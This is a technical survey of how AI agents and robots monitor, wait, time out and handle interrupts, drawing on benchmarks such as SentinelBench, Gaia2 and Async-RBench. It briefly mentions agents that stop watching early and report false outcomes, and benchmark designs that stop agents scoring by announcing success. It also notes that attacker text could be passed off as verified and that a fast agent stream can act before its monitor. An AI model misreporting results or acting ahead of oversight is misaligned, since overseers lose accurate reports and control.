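The post introduces SentinelStep, a monitoring step for Magentic-UI. Magentic-UI is a prototype in which a language model drafts a plan that the user can edit. A SentinelStep consists of the actions that collect the information, the condition that ends the wait, and the polling interval. The agent carries out the actions, then a coordinating program called the orchestrator checks the condition. If the condition is false, the orchestrator schedules the next check and resets the agent.

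The model estimates the first interval between checks from the task, since email needs checking more often than a company's quarterly results. SentinelStep then adjusts the interval according to what it observes. Each reset returns the agent to its state after the first check, which keeps the context from growing, so the hundredth check uses about as many tokens as the second. An agent tracking an airfare can still compare the current fare with the first one it saw, but it can't tell whether the fare has been rising or falling since yesterday, because the reset removes the checks in between.

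Microsoft Research tested SentinelStep on simulated websites, where researchers could schedule the event the agent was waiting for. For waits of up to a minute, success rates were high with or without SentinelStep. SentinelStep raised the success rate from 5.6% to 33.3% for one-hour waits and from 5.6% to 38.9% for two-hour waits. These percentages match one, six and seven successes out of 18, so the samples were probably small.

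### SentinelBench

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) expanded these simulated websites into a public benchmark of 100 tasks on ten sites, including an email service, a calendar, a stock-trading site and a music service. A server plays back a script of events during each task, so emails arrive and prices move regardless of what the agent does.

In 38 passive tasks, the agent only has to watch for an event and report it, such as a share price reaching $520. In 42 active tasks, it also has to act on the site, for example by opening conversations to look for an attachment or liking a song whose lyrics mention a subway. In the other 20 tasks, the awaited event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out. Without these tasks, an agent could score well by always announcing success just before the end.

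The researchers gave three models the same browser and one of two tools for waiting. The `sleep(time)` tool blocks the agent for a chosen number of seconds, after which the agent has to look at the page again. The `wait_for(condition, timeout)` tool watches the page on the agent's behalf:

1. It saves the text of the page as a baseline.
2. Every second, it reads the page again and uses ordinary code to find passages that differ from the baseline.
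3. It discards any passages that the model has already judged.
4. If any passages remain, it asks the model whether they meet the condition, and a "yes" ends the wait.
5. After each "no", it doubles the minimum gap between questions, up to 60 seconds.
6. It reloads the page after three minutes, after another six, and then every eight, because some pages don't update themselves.
7. If the timeout passes, it reloads the page and asks the model about all differences from the baseline.

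The tool makes most checks almost free, because it calls the model only when the text has changed. The results were as follows:

| Longest wait | Model | Tool | Tasks completed | Median cost | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | GPT-5.4 | `wait_for` | 75% | $0.23 | 51.7 s |
| 10 minutes | GPT-5.4 | `sleep` | 68% | $1.17 | 42.3 s |
| 10 minutes | GPT-4o | `wait_for` | 48% | $0.13 | 22.8 s |
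| 10 minutes | GPT-4o | `sleep` | 46% | $0.29 | 48.6 s |
| 10 minutes | Qwen 3.5 9B | `wait_for` | 48% | $0.01 | 60.1 s |
| 10 minutes | Qwen 3.5 9B | `sleep` | 49% | $0.02 | 123.8 s |
| 40 minutes | GPT-5.4 | `wait_for` | 69% | $0.48 | 54.8 s |
| 40 minutes | GPT-5.4 | `sleep` | 56% | $4.65 | 38.9 s |

The clearest difference is in cost. Agents with `sleep` paused for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or didn't pause at all, and the model had to examine the page after every pause. When the researchers stretched the tasks from 10 to 40 minutes, the median cost of `sleep` for GPT-5.4 rose almost exactly fourfold. This matches the polling formula, in which the term $cW/T$ quadruples if the wait is four times as long and the interval stays the same. The cost of `wait_for` about doubled. The most expensive task with `sleep` cost $31.15.

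GPT-5.4 also completed more tasks with `wait_for`. In the 10-minute version, it completed six more passive tasks and five more in which nothing happened, but four fewer active ones. With `sleep`, it sometimes stopped watching early and reported that the event hadn't occurred. This was also the main cause of failure with `sleep` in the 40-minute version. Neither of the other models had this problem in tasks where nothing happened, so it may be specific to GPT-5.4 at the low reasoning setting used in the test.

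On active tasks, all three models did worse with `wait_for` than with `sleep`. GPT-5.4 completed 50% of them with `wait_for` and 60% with `sleep`, Qwen 24% and 36%, and GPT-4o 12% and 14%. This is probably because `wait_for` watches a single page, while an active task may require opening several. For example, an attachment in a conversation that the agent hasn't opened doesn't change the text of the page `wait_for` is watching.

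GPT-5.4 also reacted more slowly with `wait_for`, by 9 seconds in the shorter tasks and 16 in the longer ones. The comparison isn't exact, because it covers only successful runs, and the agent succeeded on different tasks with each tool. Reaction time also includes everything the agent does after noticing the event, such as filling in the form that notifies the user. With pauses of 5 to 10 seconds, waiting for the next check would account for only a few of the 42 seconds GPT-5.4 took to react with `sleep`.

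The `wait_for` algorithm has two gaps that a designer could close. First, on a page that needs reloading, a change just after the three-minute reload goes undetected until minute nine, unless the timeout comes first. Second, if the fare changes after the model's last look but before the tool saves its baseline, the baseline includes the new fare and the tool finds no difference to report. Testing the condition on the baseline itself would fix this.

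The scripted events also limit what the benchmark can test. The researchers scheduled each awaited event at random, and a language model chose most of the other times, so a monitor would gain nothing by learning when airlines usually change their fares. The awaited conditions tend to stay true, so an agent that checks late can still pass. The benchmark doesn't yet test brief opportunities, such as a share price that dips below a limit and recovers, or vague requests, such as watching for "urgent" bug reports. It doesn't compare polling with notifications either, because its agents can only look at web pages, whereas Gaia2 provides a notification queue.

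### Waiting for the current step to end

In the usual agent loop, a report that arrives during a model or tool call waits for the next step boundary, the point between two rounds.

If every step lasts $L$ seconds, the average wait is $L/2$, for the same reason as with polling. Real steps vary in length, and a notice is more likely to arrive during a long one. The average wait is then:

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{E[L^2]}{2\,E[L]}$$

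$E$ means the average over all steps. Suppose the travel agent takes nine steps of 5 seconds each and one of 10 minutes. The average step lasts just over a minute, but the average wait is 4 minutes and 39 seconds. Making the nine short steps faster would barely change this, because the one long call causes nearly all the delay.

If the long step is a tool call, the harness can run the tool in the background and return control to the agent. It can also end a pause early when a relevant notice arrives. The `sleep` tool in SentinelBench can't be interrupted this way, because it blocks the program until the time is up. A fixed rule that blocks the purchase doesn't have to wait for the model.

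### Robots that commit to a second of movement

Robots controlled by neural networks have a similar problem. The network, or policy, usually turns each camera image into a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes a policy that predicts $H$ actions, of which the robot carries out the first $s$ before switching to a new chunk. If the robot commits to 50 actions at 50 per second, nothing new can influence its movements for one second, in which time the warehouse cart travels 1.5 metres.

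Using fewer actions from each chunk makes the robot more responsive but can make its movements jerky, because consecutive chunks may follow different plans. For example, one plan may pass an obstacle on the left and the next may pass it on the right.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, worked out how long such a robot takes to react. Let $t_{\text{infer}}$ be the time the policy needs to compute a chunk and $t_{\text{exec}}$ the time the robot spends carrying out the part it uses. If something happens just before the policy takes its next image, the reaction takes only $t_{\text{infer}}$. If it happens just afterwards, the robot also has to wait for a whole cycle. The average lies halfway between these extremes:

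| How the policy computes the next chunk | Average reaction time | With $t_{\text{infer}}$ = 0.1 s and $t_{\text{exec}}$ = 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| While the robot stands still | $1.5\,t_{\text{infer}} + 0.5\,t_{\text{exec}}$ | 0.65 s |
| While the robot carries out the previous chunk | $t_{\text{infer}} + 0.5\,t_{\text{exec}}$ | 0.60 s |

Computing in the background makes the robot move without pauses, but in this example it shortens the average reaction time by only a twentieth of a second. Lu and colleagues therefore changed how the policy computes a chunk. It normally refines all the actions together in about ten steps. Their version finishes the next action in one step and sends it to the robot while still refining the later ones. The tenfold speed-up applies only to computing the next action, so the total reaction time falls by a smaller factor. They demonstrated the method on a robot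 that plays table tennis.

Computing in the background also means that the robot carries out the new actions in a scene that has changed since the camera image was taken. *VLASH* (2025) partly corrects for this by adding up the movements already under way and giving the policy the robot's expected state. Those movements can be used to predict where the robot's arm will be, but not where a worker will step next.

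Another approach is to vary the interval. *React When You Need To* (2026) proposes long gaps between computations while the scene stays much the same and short ones after a significant change. Like SentinelStep, this method checks more often when something is happening. However, a detector that needs less computation has to notice the change first, and if it misses the change, the robot keeps the long gap.

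### Reading new input while the model reasons

A language model can spend minutes on a single reasoning step. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* presents AsyncLLM, a framework that lets the model receive new information during this time. It runs several streams of text from the same model at once. Each stream writes to its own block of memory and can read the others. If an email arrives, the harness can put it in a block that the reasoning stream reads, and the email can then influence the next token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes.

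The difficulty is that a model's memory of a text depends on the order of its parts. Inserting a new block would normally force the model to process everything after it again. In standard attention layers, AsyncLLM avoids this by adjusting the position of the token the model is currently processing, which leaves the stored text unchanged. Many recent models also have layers that compress the past into a matrix $S$. Each block of text changes this matrix according to the same kind of formula:

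$$S_{\text{after}} = S_{\text{before}}\,A + B$$

AsyncLLM stores $A$ and $B$ for each block, so it can combine blocks in a new order by applying their formulas in that order, without rereading the text.

The researchers tested AsyncLLM on 34 tasks in which an agent watches a running program's log for faults such as memory leaks. A quick test, called a probe, reads each new piece of the log and decides whether it deserves attention. If it does, a background stream reasons about it while the probe continues reading. A further probe checks whether the reasoning has produced an answer. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the results were:

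| Agent | Correct answers out of 34 | Share of the log seen before answering | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole log, then answers | 21 | 100% | 8,452 |
| Can answer after each piece | 16 | 59% | 6,641 |
| Can skip pieces that seem unimportant | 9 | 66% | 3,686 |
| AsyncLLM | 19 | 55% | 3,837 |

AsyncLLM answered much earlier than the agent that read the whole log, but got two fewer tasks right. It got only three more right than the agent that could answer after each piece, and with a smaller model it got one fewer right than that agent, though it again answered sooner. It also saves less computing than the last column suggests, because one run can produce a token for each active stream. About two streams were active on average, so AsyncLLM generated roughly 7,900 tokens.

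These agents also needed an instruction to ignore problems unrelated to resource use. Without it, the larger model spent so long on irrelevant details that it fell behind the log, and its accuracy dropped below 10%.

The probe is another weak point, because the reasoning stream receives only what the probe passes on. In a test on football videos, the probes scored between 0.61 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained for live video scored lower, at 0.56, but the probes' scores are still far too low for a safety check. AsyncLLM did better on simpler tests in which a correction arrived while the model was solving a problem. Its accuracy fell when the correction came late, partly because the model had sometimes already answered.

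### What an interruption does to reasoning

A model may not use a message that arrives in the middle of its reasoning. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) stopped models partway through mathematics and programming problems, inserted a message, and let them continue. The message was a demand for an immediate answer, a request to hurry, or a correction to a detail of the problem.

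Models that had to answer immediately usually did better the longer they had already been reasoning. But after an early interruption on a hard problem, some models wrote answers up to ten times longer than normal because they continued reasoning inside the answer. In programming tasks, they did this in code comments. A harness that interrupts a model for an immediate answer may therefore still have to wait for it.

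Requests to hurry had little effect on accuracy for easy problems. On hard ones, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call "panic", and accuracy fell by up to 30%. For the travel agent, a message such as "the fare is rising, decide quickly" could be worse than a plain statement of the new fare.

Corrections caused the largest losses, with accuracy falling by up to 60% when they arrived late. Models often treated the correction as suspect and returned to the original problem, even though they had been instructed to expect updates. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice saying that it had verified the update solved this on the easier mathematics problems, but helped less on competition mathematics and programming. Continuing after a correction usually took less text than starting again, so interrupting can save work when the model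 uses the correction.

If a harness adds this sentence to text from a web page, the model can end up claiming to have checked a false message from an attacker. The harness should use the sentence only for facts it has verified itself, such as a fare it has just fetched from the airline.

The main results come from fairly small open models, and larger ones may cope better. Wu and colleagues couldn't run the same test on closed models, because the APIs for those models don't allow text to be inserted into the reasoning. With a closed model, a harness can either wait for the step to end or cancel the call and restart it with the new information, which discards the reasoning so far. Some coding tools accept new instructions during a running request, but *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* notes that the tools' makers haven't disclosed how this works.

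### Actions already under way

An agent may already have changed something by the time an interrupt arrives. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using 165 tasks on simulated websites, where earlier clicks and entries remain in place. About 60% of the way through a task, the user sent a message that added, corrected or withdrew part of the request.

When the message added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and the weakest completed about 23%. Most of the successes came within ten actions. The models would probably have failed some of these tasks even without an interruption, so the failures don't measure how badly they handled the message. *Async-RBench* (2026) scores the response to each event separately from the success of the whole task.

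A tool call that the harness has already sent is harder to handle. Suppose the fare notice arrives two seconds after the order has gone to the airline. The harness can stop the model and stop waiting for the reply, but neither cancels the order. The airline may already have issued the ticket, or it may be about to refuse the order because of the new fare.

The harness should therefore record the order's result as unknown and ask the airline whether the order exists before the agent does anything else about the flight. If it records the order as cancelled, the agent may buy a second ticket. Cancelling the half-finished purchase requires a separate request, which can also fail.

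Running a monitor alongside the agent doesn't remove this problem. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* warns that a fast stream may send a harmful action before a slower stream monitoring it can intervene. If the agent can't undo a purchase, the harness has to hold the order until the fare check returns, even if this makes every purchase a few seconds slower.

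## Timeouts, heartbeats and permissions that expire

A harness that holds an order until the fare check returns also needs a rule for when the check never returns. Otherwise the travel agent waits indefinitely, and no error message arrives to end the wait. Several mechanisms solve this by treating the passing of time as an event:

| Mechanism | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | a limit on how long one party waits for an expected event | the harness stops waiting for a fare after 10 seconds |
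| Deadline | the moment by which an action has to be complete | the agent must book the flight by 17:00 |
| Heartbeat | a regular signal whose absence suggests that its sender has failed or lost contact | the cart reports to the warehouse's traffic controller every second |
| Watchdog timer | a countdown that a working program has to keep restarting, and that stops or restarts the program if it reaches zero | a separate circuit brakes the cart if its control program freezes |
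| Lease | a permission that lapses at a set time unless its holder renews it | the traffic controller gives the cart an aisle for 10 seconds |

To meet a task's deadline, the harness has to limit each call to the time left for the whole task. A fixed timeout on each call isn't enough, because five consecutive calls of 29 seconds each stay within a 30-second timeout but together miss a two-minute deadline.

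Heartbeats and leases differ in which side has to act when contact is lost. A missing heartbeat alerts the traffic controller that something may be wrong, but the cart may still be driving. If the cart's lease runs out, it has to stop itself, even if no message can reach it.

### Slow or failed

Suppose the harness has waited 10 seconds for the airline's reply. The airline's server may have crashed, the network may have lost the request, or the server may be busy and about to answer. The harness can't distinguish these cases, because no reply has arrived in any of them. If replies can take any length of time, no timeout is long enough to prove that the server has failed.

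*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) uses two properties, completeness and accuracy, to describe failure detectors that can make mistakes. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every process that has crashed. Accuracy limits how often it suspects processes that are still working. A detector can achieve completeness alone by suspecting every process, or accuracy alone by suspecting none. Shortening a timeout detects real failures sooner but produces more false suspicions.

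Chandra and Toueg proved that a group of computers can agree on a value even if their failure detectors make infinitely many mistakes, though with some detectors a majority of the computers must keep working. This is possible because a false suspicion that a computer has failed may delay the agreement but can't make it wrong. An agent's harness should likewise ensure that a mistaken timeout only delays the task and doesn't lead the agent to buy a second ticket.

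Completeness requires only that the detector eventually report a failure. A detector that takes an hour to report a dead cart is still complete, so the designer also has to set a time limit in seconds.

### Choosing the limit

If a share $p$ of healthy calls takes longer than the timeout, the chance of at least one false timeout in $n$ independent calls is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the chance $p$ of a false timeout on each call is 1%, a task of 200 calls has an 87% chance of at least one, compared with 2% if $p$ is 0.01%. A time limit that rarely interrupts a single call can therefore interrupt most long tasks.

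Suppose 1% of healthy fare requests take longer than 10 seconds and 0.01% take longer than 60. The 60-second limit prevents nearly all false timeouts, but the harness then takes a minute to detect a real failure. It could instead wait 10 seconds, retry, and report a failure only if the second request also takes too long. The chance of two healthy requests in a row being slow is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, so the harness detects a failure in 20 seconds with the same 2% risk per task.

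This works only if the two delays are independent. An overloaded server is slow for every request, and thousands of clients that all retry after 10 seconds will overload it further. Harnesses usually reduce this problem by waiting longer before each retry and adding a random delay. Retrying also has to be harmless, which is true of reading a fare but not of paying for a ticket.

### Payments that time out

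If a payment request to an airline times out, the airline may never have received it, may still be processing it, or may have charged the card and sent a confirmation that got lost. Resending the request is correct in the first case but may charge the card twice in the other two.

An idempotency key makes the retry safe. (An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.) The process has four steps:

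1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a unique key for this purchase and saves it where a crash won't erase it.
2. It sends the key with the payment request.
3. The seller's server records the key before it charges the card, and later stores the result with it.
4. If the request times out, the harness sends it again with the same key. The server returns the stored result, or reports that the payment is still in progress, and doesn't charge the card again.

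Each purchase needs a single idempotency key that the harness reuses for every retry. If the harness creates a new key for every tool call, a model that responds to a timeout by calling `buy_flight` again will buy a second ticket. A changed fare requires a new key, but the harness must first find out what happened to the original order. Servers eventually delete old keys, so a retry the following week may count as a new purchase.

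Some sellers don't support idempotency keys. The harness then has to check whether the order exists, as it does after an interrupted purchase. This is less reliable than using a key, because the first request may still be in a queue when the search finds no order.

A language model shouldn't have to sort out duplicate results itself, because ordinary code can remove them before the model reads them. In *Async-RBench*, a main agent keeps working while helper agents send it results. The nine agents tested scored between 19.2 and 45.1 overall for their responses to events. They averaged only 8.6 when a result arrived twice or an old one arrived again, and 12.2 when a helper failed, the two lowest averages for any type of event.

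### Watchdogs and progress

A frozen program can't run the code that would report the freeze. If the travel agent's harness checks its time limit only between steps, a tool call that never returns prevents the check. A watchdog therefore has to run in a separate process, and for the cart it should run on a separate circuit with its own clock.

A heartbeat can also continue after useful work has stopped. Programs often send heartbeats from a background thread, which keeps running when the main loop is stuck. The cart could report every second that it is working while its planner keeps reusing the same laser scan. The cart should restart its watchdog only after receiving a new scan, checking the path and sending a command to the wheels.

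Progress is harder to define for a software agent. The travel agent that sends the same rejected request eleven times is producing text and tool calls but getting no closer to a booking. A watchdog could count the planned results the agent has achieved and limit the time since the last one. However, this limit would also stop an agent that is properly waiting twenty minutes for its manager. The harness can allow for such a wait by recording what the agent is waiting for and when the wait must end.

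An agent can also report its own problems. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, studied systems in which one model, the orchestrator, assigns parts of a task to other agents. They removed these agents' tools at random mid-task and compared three ways for the orchestrator to intervene. It could check every 5, 10 or 20 steps, step in only when an agent finished or reported an error, or wait for an agent to pause and ask for help. Agents that could ask for help recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. Frequent checks also improved recovery, but they used more resources, and on Gaia2 they could disrupt the work enough to lower overall success.

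An orchestrator that waits for an agent to finish effectively polls once per run, so the average delay is half the run. If the run lasts $H$ steps, the chance that the orchestrator intervenes within $d$ steps of a problem is $d/H$. Feng and colleagues used a default limit of 30 steps, so an agent that runs to the limit has a 10% chance of getting help within three steps.

But a missing tool is easy for an agent to recognise. An agent stuck in a frozen call can't ask for help, and one that wrongly records a task as complete has no reason to. Requests for help can shorten many delays, but the external watchdog still has to cover cases where the agent doesn't ask.

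### A lease on an aisle

The warehouse's traffic controller prevents collisions between carts by leasing each aisle to one cart at a time. Suppose a lease lasts $L$ = 10 seconds, the cart needs $t_{\text{stop}}$ = 2 seconds to stop, and the two clocks may disagree by $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 seconds. Unless the cart renews the lease, it has to start braking at:

$$t_{\text{brake}} = L - t_{\text{stop}} - \varepsilon = 10 - 2 - 0.5 = 7.5 \text{ seconds}$$

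The cart should count these seconds from when it sent its request. If it counts from when the reply arrived, a reply that took three seconds makes the lease seem three seconds longer than it is, and the cart will still be moving when the controller gives the aisle to another cart.

The cart also has to request renewal early enough to retry if a message is lost. If it allows one second per attempt and starts at second 5, it can make two full attempts before it has to brake. If it starts at second 7, one lost message will stop it.

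A longer lease tolerates longer network failures, but it keeps the aisle reserved for longer after a cart fails. An expired lease doesn't mean the aisle is empty. A cart that loses power at second 3 is still there at second 10, so the controller needs a report or a sensor reading before it sends another cart in. Workers on foot hold no leases, so the cart has to keep scanning for them even when the aisle is reserved for it.

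Leases on digital resources have a different weakness. Suppose a harness obtains a 10-second lease to change a booking and then waits 40 seconds for a language model. By the time it sends the change, another agent may hold the lease. A fencing token prevents the late change from taking effect. The lease service gives each new lease a higher number, the harness includes that number in its request, and the booking system rejects any request with a number lower than the highest it has received. This check isn't possible for a physical space such as an aisle, so a cart has to brake before its lease expires.

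### Gaia2: a clock that keeps running

Most of these mechanisms depend on an agent or its harness acting at the right moment. Gaia2, a benchmark from Froger and colleagues at Meta, tests whether language models can act on time. It simulates a smartphone with twelve apps, such as email, a calendar, a shop and a cab service, and gives the agent 101 tools to use them. The full benchmark has 1,120 scenarios.

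The simulated clock keeps running while the model produces its answer, so emails can arrive and deadlines can pass. If an outage interrupts the model's service, the researchers pause the clock and then add only the time the answer took. When the agent calls a tool for waiting, the simulation jumps from one scheduled event to the next, so a long wait takes little real time.

The notification queue reaches the model only between steps. By default, it includes new emails, messages, cancelled rides and calendar changes, but not new products in the shop. An agent told to buy a pair of shoes as soon as they become available therefore has to keep checking the shop.

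The benchmark groups its scenarios by the ability they mainly test, and two of these groups involve changing conditions:

- **Adaptability** scenarios change the situation in response to something the agent did. For example, the agent arranges to view a property with the user's friend, who then suggests another property or time.
- **Time** scenarios require an action at a certain moment, within a total of five minutes. In one, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

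In Time scenarios, the agent may act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late, so the cab order has to go out between 2:55 and 3:25. The benchmark sets the expected time for an "immediate" action at 2 seconds after the event, which gives the agent 27 seconds to react.

Adaptability scenarios put much less pressure on the agent, because the change comes only after the agent has told the user that it has finished the first part of the task. A high score therefore shows that a model can revise its work, but not that it can notice a change quickly or in the middle of a step.

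Froger and colleagues published these results in 2025, with thinking time counted. Execution scenarios, which require a series of actions but have no deadline, are included for comparison:

| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
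| Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking | 62.1% | 42.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 38.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 17.5% | 7.3% |

More reasoning helped GPT-5 with everything except deadlines. When the researchers stopped counting thinking time, its Time score at high reasoning effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slow answers therefore caused many of the failures, but GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the scenarios when its thinking time didn't count.

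### Newer results

These models are now more than a year old. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* lists scores that developers report themselves, and as of June 2026 its latest entry was from 30 September 2025.

Feng and colleagues report the newest scores, from 32 Time scenarios. With a simple agent loop, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 21.9% of them, Gemini 3 Flash 25.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 28.1%. When agents could ask an orchestrator for help, Gemini 3 Flash gained four scenarios (reaching 37.5%), DeepSeek-V3.2 gained one and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained none.

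All of these scores are well above the 8.5% that led in 2025, but they don't show how much models have improved. The new test used a small selection of scenarios, and a fair comparison would also have to count thinking time in the same way. The choice of harness and scenarios can change scores a great deal. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed about 7% of a small version of Gaia2 in *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), but averaged 33.6% across the four groups that Feng and colleagues tested.

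Other benchmarks may not penalise lateness at all. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) compares tests in which agents operate graphical interfaces. A late action affects success in DynaCU-Bench but not in Windows Agent Arena, even though the state of the task in Windows Agent Arena can change while the model computes. A high score on a test that ignores lateness is little evidence of whether an agent can meet a deadline.

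### Faster models, less thinking or timers

A faster model helps with every deadline, but the 2025 results suggest that the benefit is limited. GPT-5 completed only about a third of the Time scenarios even when its answers took no time, so a faster version of the same model probably would not do much better.

Reducing deliberation is a poor general solution. Lowering GPT-5's reasoning effort from high to minimal raised its Time score by 5.2 percentage points but lowered its Execution score by 37.3. More thinking also doesn't always make an agent slower. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote more text per step with thinking than without it, but needed fewer steps and scored slightly higher on Time. Froger and colleagues suggest adapting the amount of reasoning to the task, which is sensible if the agent can tell which steps are urgent.

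The researchers also let models make several tool calls at once. On Time scenarios, this saved GPT-5 at low effort an average of 207 seconds, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet saved an average of 8 seconds, and its score rose from 8.1% to 9.5%. The researchers conclude that the main limit is the models, not the agent loop. That limit must include slow answers, though, since Claude 4 Sonnet reached 26.7% when thinking time didn't count. The average time saved also doesn't show whether the action with a deadline happened any sooner.

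Human annotators could solve every Gaia2 task, but they took longer than all the models, partly because they used a graphical interface. Finishing a task quickly is a different skill from acting at the right time. For example, someone who has to order a cab three minutes from now can choose the cab while waiting and press the button when the three minutes are up.

A harness can also use a timer to send an action that the model prepared in advance. Gaia2's agents already have a tool that wakes them after a set time, but the model then has to generate its next step, which delays the action. If the model has already prepared the complete cab order, the harness can send it at three minutes without another model call, so the order is on time even if the model takes a whole minute to think. The same method works for buying shoes when they are listed below a certain price, because ordinary code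 can check the price and submit the prepared order.

Froger and colleagues didn't test prepared actions, so it is unknown how much these would improve the scores. Prepared actions also can't cover every task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to invite people to a party, wait a minute for replies, and immediately report how many glasses to buy. The agent can update its count as each reply arrives, so little work remains at the end. But a last-second reply such as "I might bring my sister" still requires a quick model.

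A prepared action also needs a final check before it runs. If a colleague writes "I've ordered the cab" at 2:58, the timer shouldn't order a second one at 3:00. Ordinary code can detect the new message and hold the order while the model reads it. The model's reading may use up part of the 25 seconds that Gaia2 allows, so the harness also needs a rule for what to do if the model takes too long.

The check should use the time a message arrived, not the time the model read it. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent had to book a cab if a client confirmed by email. An email notification arrived after the agent had concluded that the waiting period was over. The agent asked the orchestrator, which told it to read the email. The agent then booked the cab, and the benchmark accepted the booking. In a run with a different system, the agent waited 180 seconds, found no confirmation and never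 booked the cab.

Developers can test such timers without waiting in real time. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test system whose clock runs at normal speed while an agent works and skips the idle periods. The system also supplies the simulated time to the agent's own software, so timers built into existing harnesses such as Claude Code follow it. On 50 Gaia2 scenarios with Claude Haiku 4.5, results from *SCLATE* and the original system disagreed about as often as two runs of the same system did. Because repeated runs can disagree, one successful run is weak evidence that a timer works. Jung and colleagues repeated each scenario seven times on every system.

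## Deciding whether a change justifies an interrupt

While the travel agent is paying for the flight, a monitor reports that a hotel near the meeting has cut its price by 15 euros. If the harness stops the payment so that the agent can look at hotels, the airline may release the seat. A report should therefore interrupt the agent only if the answer to three questions is yes:

1. Has the world changed?
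2. Does the change affect this task?
3. Is interrupting better than continuing?

A fare of 4,120 euros may come from a misplaced decimal point, so the actual fare may not have changed. A real rise in the fare no longer affects the task once the agent has bought the ticket. The hotel's discount is real and affects the task, but the agent can consider it after the payment.

### Working out what a change affects

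If a monitor's condition comes from the agent's plan, a failed condition affects the task by definition. An email or a report from another agent has no such link to the plan, so the agent has to work out which parts of its work the message affects.

The 200 tasks in *Async-RBench* test this, because a result from a helper agent can invalidate the main agent's finished work without any warning. For example, one helper reports that the software passes its tests, and another then changes the code, so nobody has tested the current version. The benchmark has eight scenarios with 25 tasks each. The last column gives the average score of nine agents, out of 100:

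| Scenario | Example | Correct response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late official data | an invoice's details arrive after the agent has checked its summary table | adopt the data and check the record again | 29.1 |
| Outdated news | an old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement | keep the newer agreement | 40.2 |
| Conflicting results | new evidence arrives after the agent has ranked the causes of a slow database | rank by evidence, not by order of arrival | 31.2 |
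| Duplicates | a "finished" message arrives a second time | avoid repeating any work | 8.6 |
| Partial results | single columns arrive before the merged spreadsheet | treat the columns as provisional | 21.3 |
| Failed helper | a helper declines one of several deliveries | reassign that delivery and keep the other routes | 12.2 |
| Wider scope | a soundtrack arrives after the agent has planned to add it to one slide | make it play across all the slides | 57.5 |
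| Slow helper | a key diagnosis is late while fewer helpers are available | weigh waiting against cancelling and keep finished work | 60.7 |

For each event, the researchers wrote a contract that the agent doesn't see. It lists what the agent must change, preserve, avoid and recheck, and the final result it must reach. The response and the result each count for half of the score. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but didn't check the revision. It met two of the three requirements that applied and reached the right result, so its score was $100 \times (2/3 + 1)/2 = 83.3$.

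The best agent, Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 45.1. The tasks are solvable, since recovery programs written for each event scored between 96.4 and 98.8. But an agent that finishes before the event arrives scores zero, so both poor responses and early finishes lower the averages. The scenarios also use different tasks, so the low score for duplicates doesn't prove that duplicates are the hardest events to handle.

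All nine agents completed more tasks when the results arrived together, after every helper had finished, than when they arrived one at a time. Average success was 29.7% compared with 26.0%. A harness may therefore do better to collect reports that aren't urgent and deliver them together.

The researchers also told three agents to rebuild the rest of their plan after every result. Scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, while the agents made 7.5 to 10.2% more model calls. The researchers didn't report whether the agents followed this instruction, so the gain may be small because the agents ignored it or because their new plans contained the same mistakes. In either case, telling agents to replan after every message is a poor substitute for knowing which work the message affects.

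### The interruption theorem

Once a change affects the task, the agent has to compare stopping with continuing. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved a general result about this comparison for agents that choose between options, which are courses of action lasting several steps, such as "drive to the end of the aisle". Normally, the agent follows an option until it ends, and then a policy $\mu$ chooses the next one.

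Suppose the agent is partway through option $o$. It has reached state $s$, and $h$ is the history since the option began. Two values matter:

- $Q^\mu(h,o)$ is the expected total reward if the agent continues the option to its normal end and then follows $\mu$.
- $V^\mu(s)$ is the expected total reward if the agent ends the option now and lets $\mu$ choose again.

The theorem concerns a new policy $\mu'$, which is the same as $\mu$ except that it may end an option early whenever

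$$Q^\mu(h,o) < V^\mu(s)$$

The new policy $\mu'$ is at least as good as $\mu$ in every state, meaning $V^{\mu'}(s) \ge V^\mu(s)$. It is strictly better in any state from which the agent has some chance of reaching a point where it interrupts.

To see why, suppose the agent may interrupt only the current option and must then return to $\mu$. If it interrupts, it replaces the value $Q^\mu$ with the larger value $V^\mu$, and otherwise nothing changes. Allowing the agent to interrupt one option therefore can't lower the expected reward. The same argument applies to every later option.

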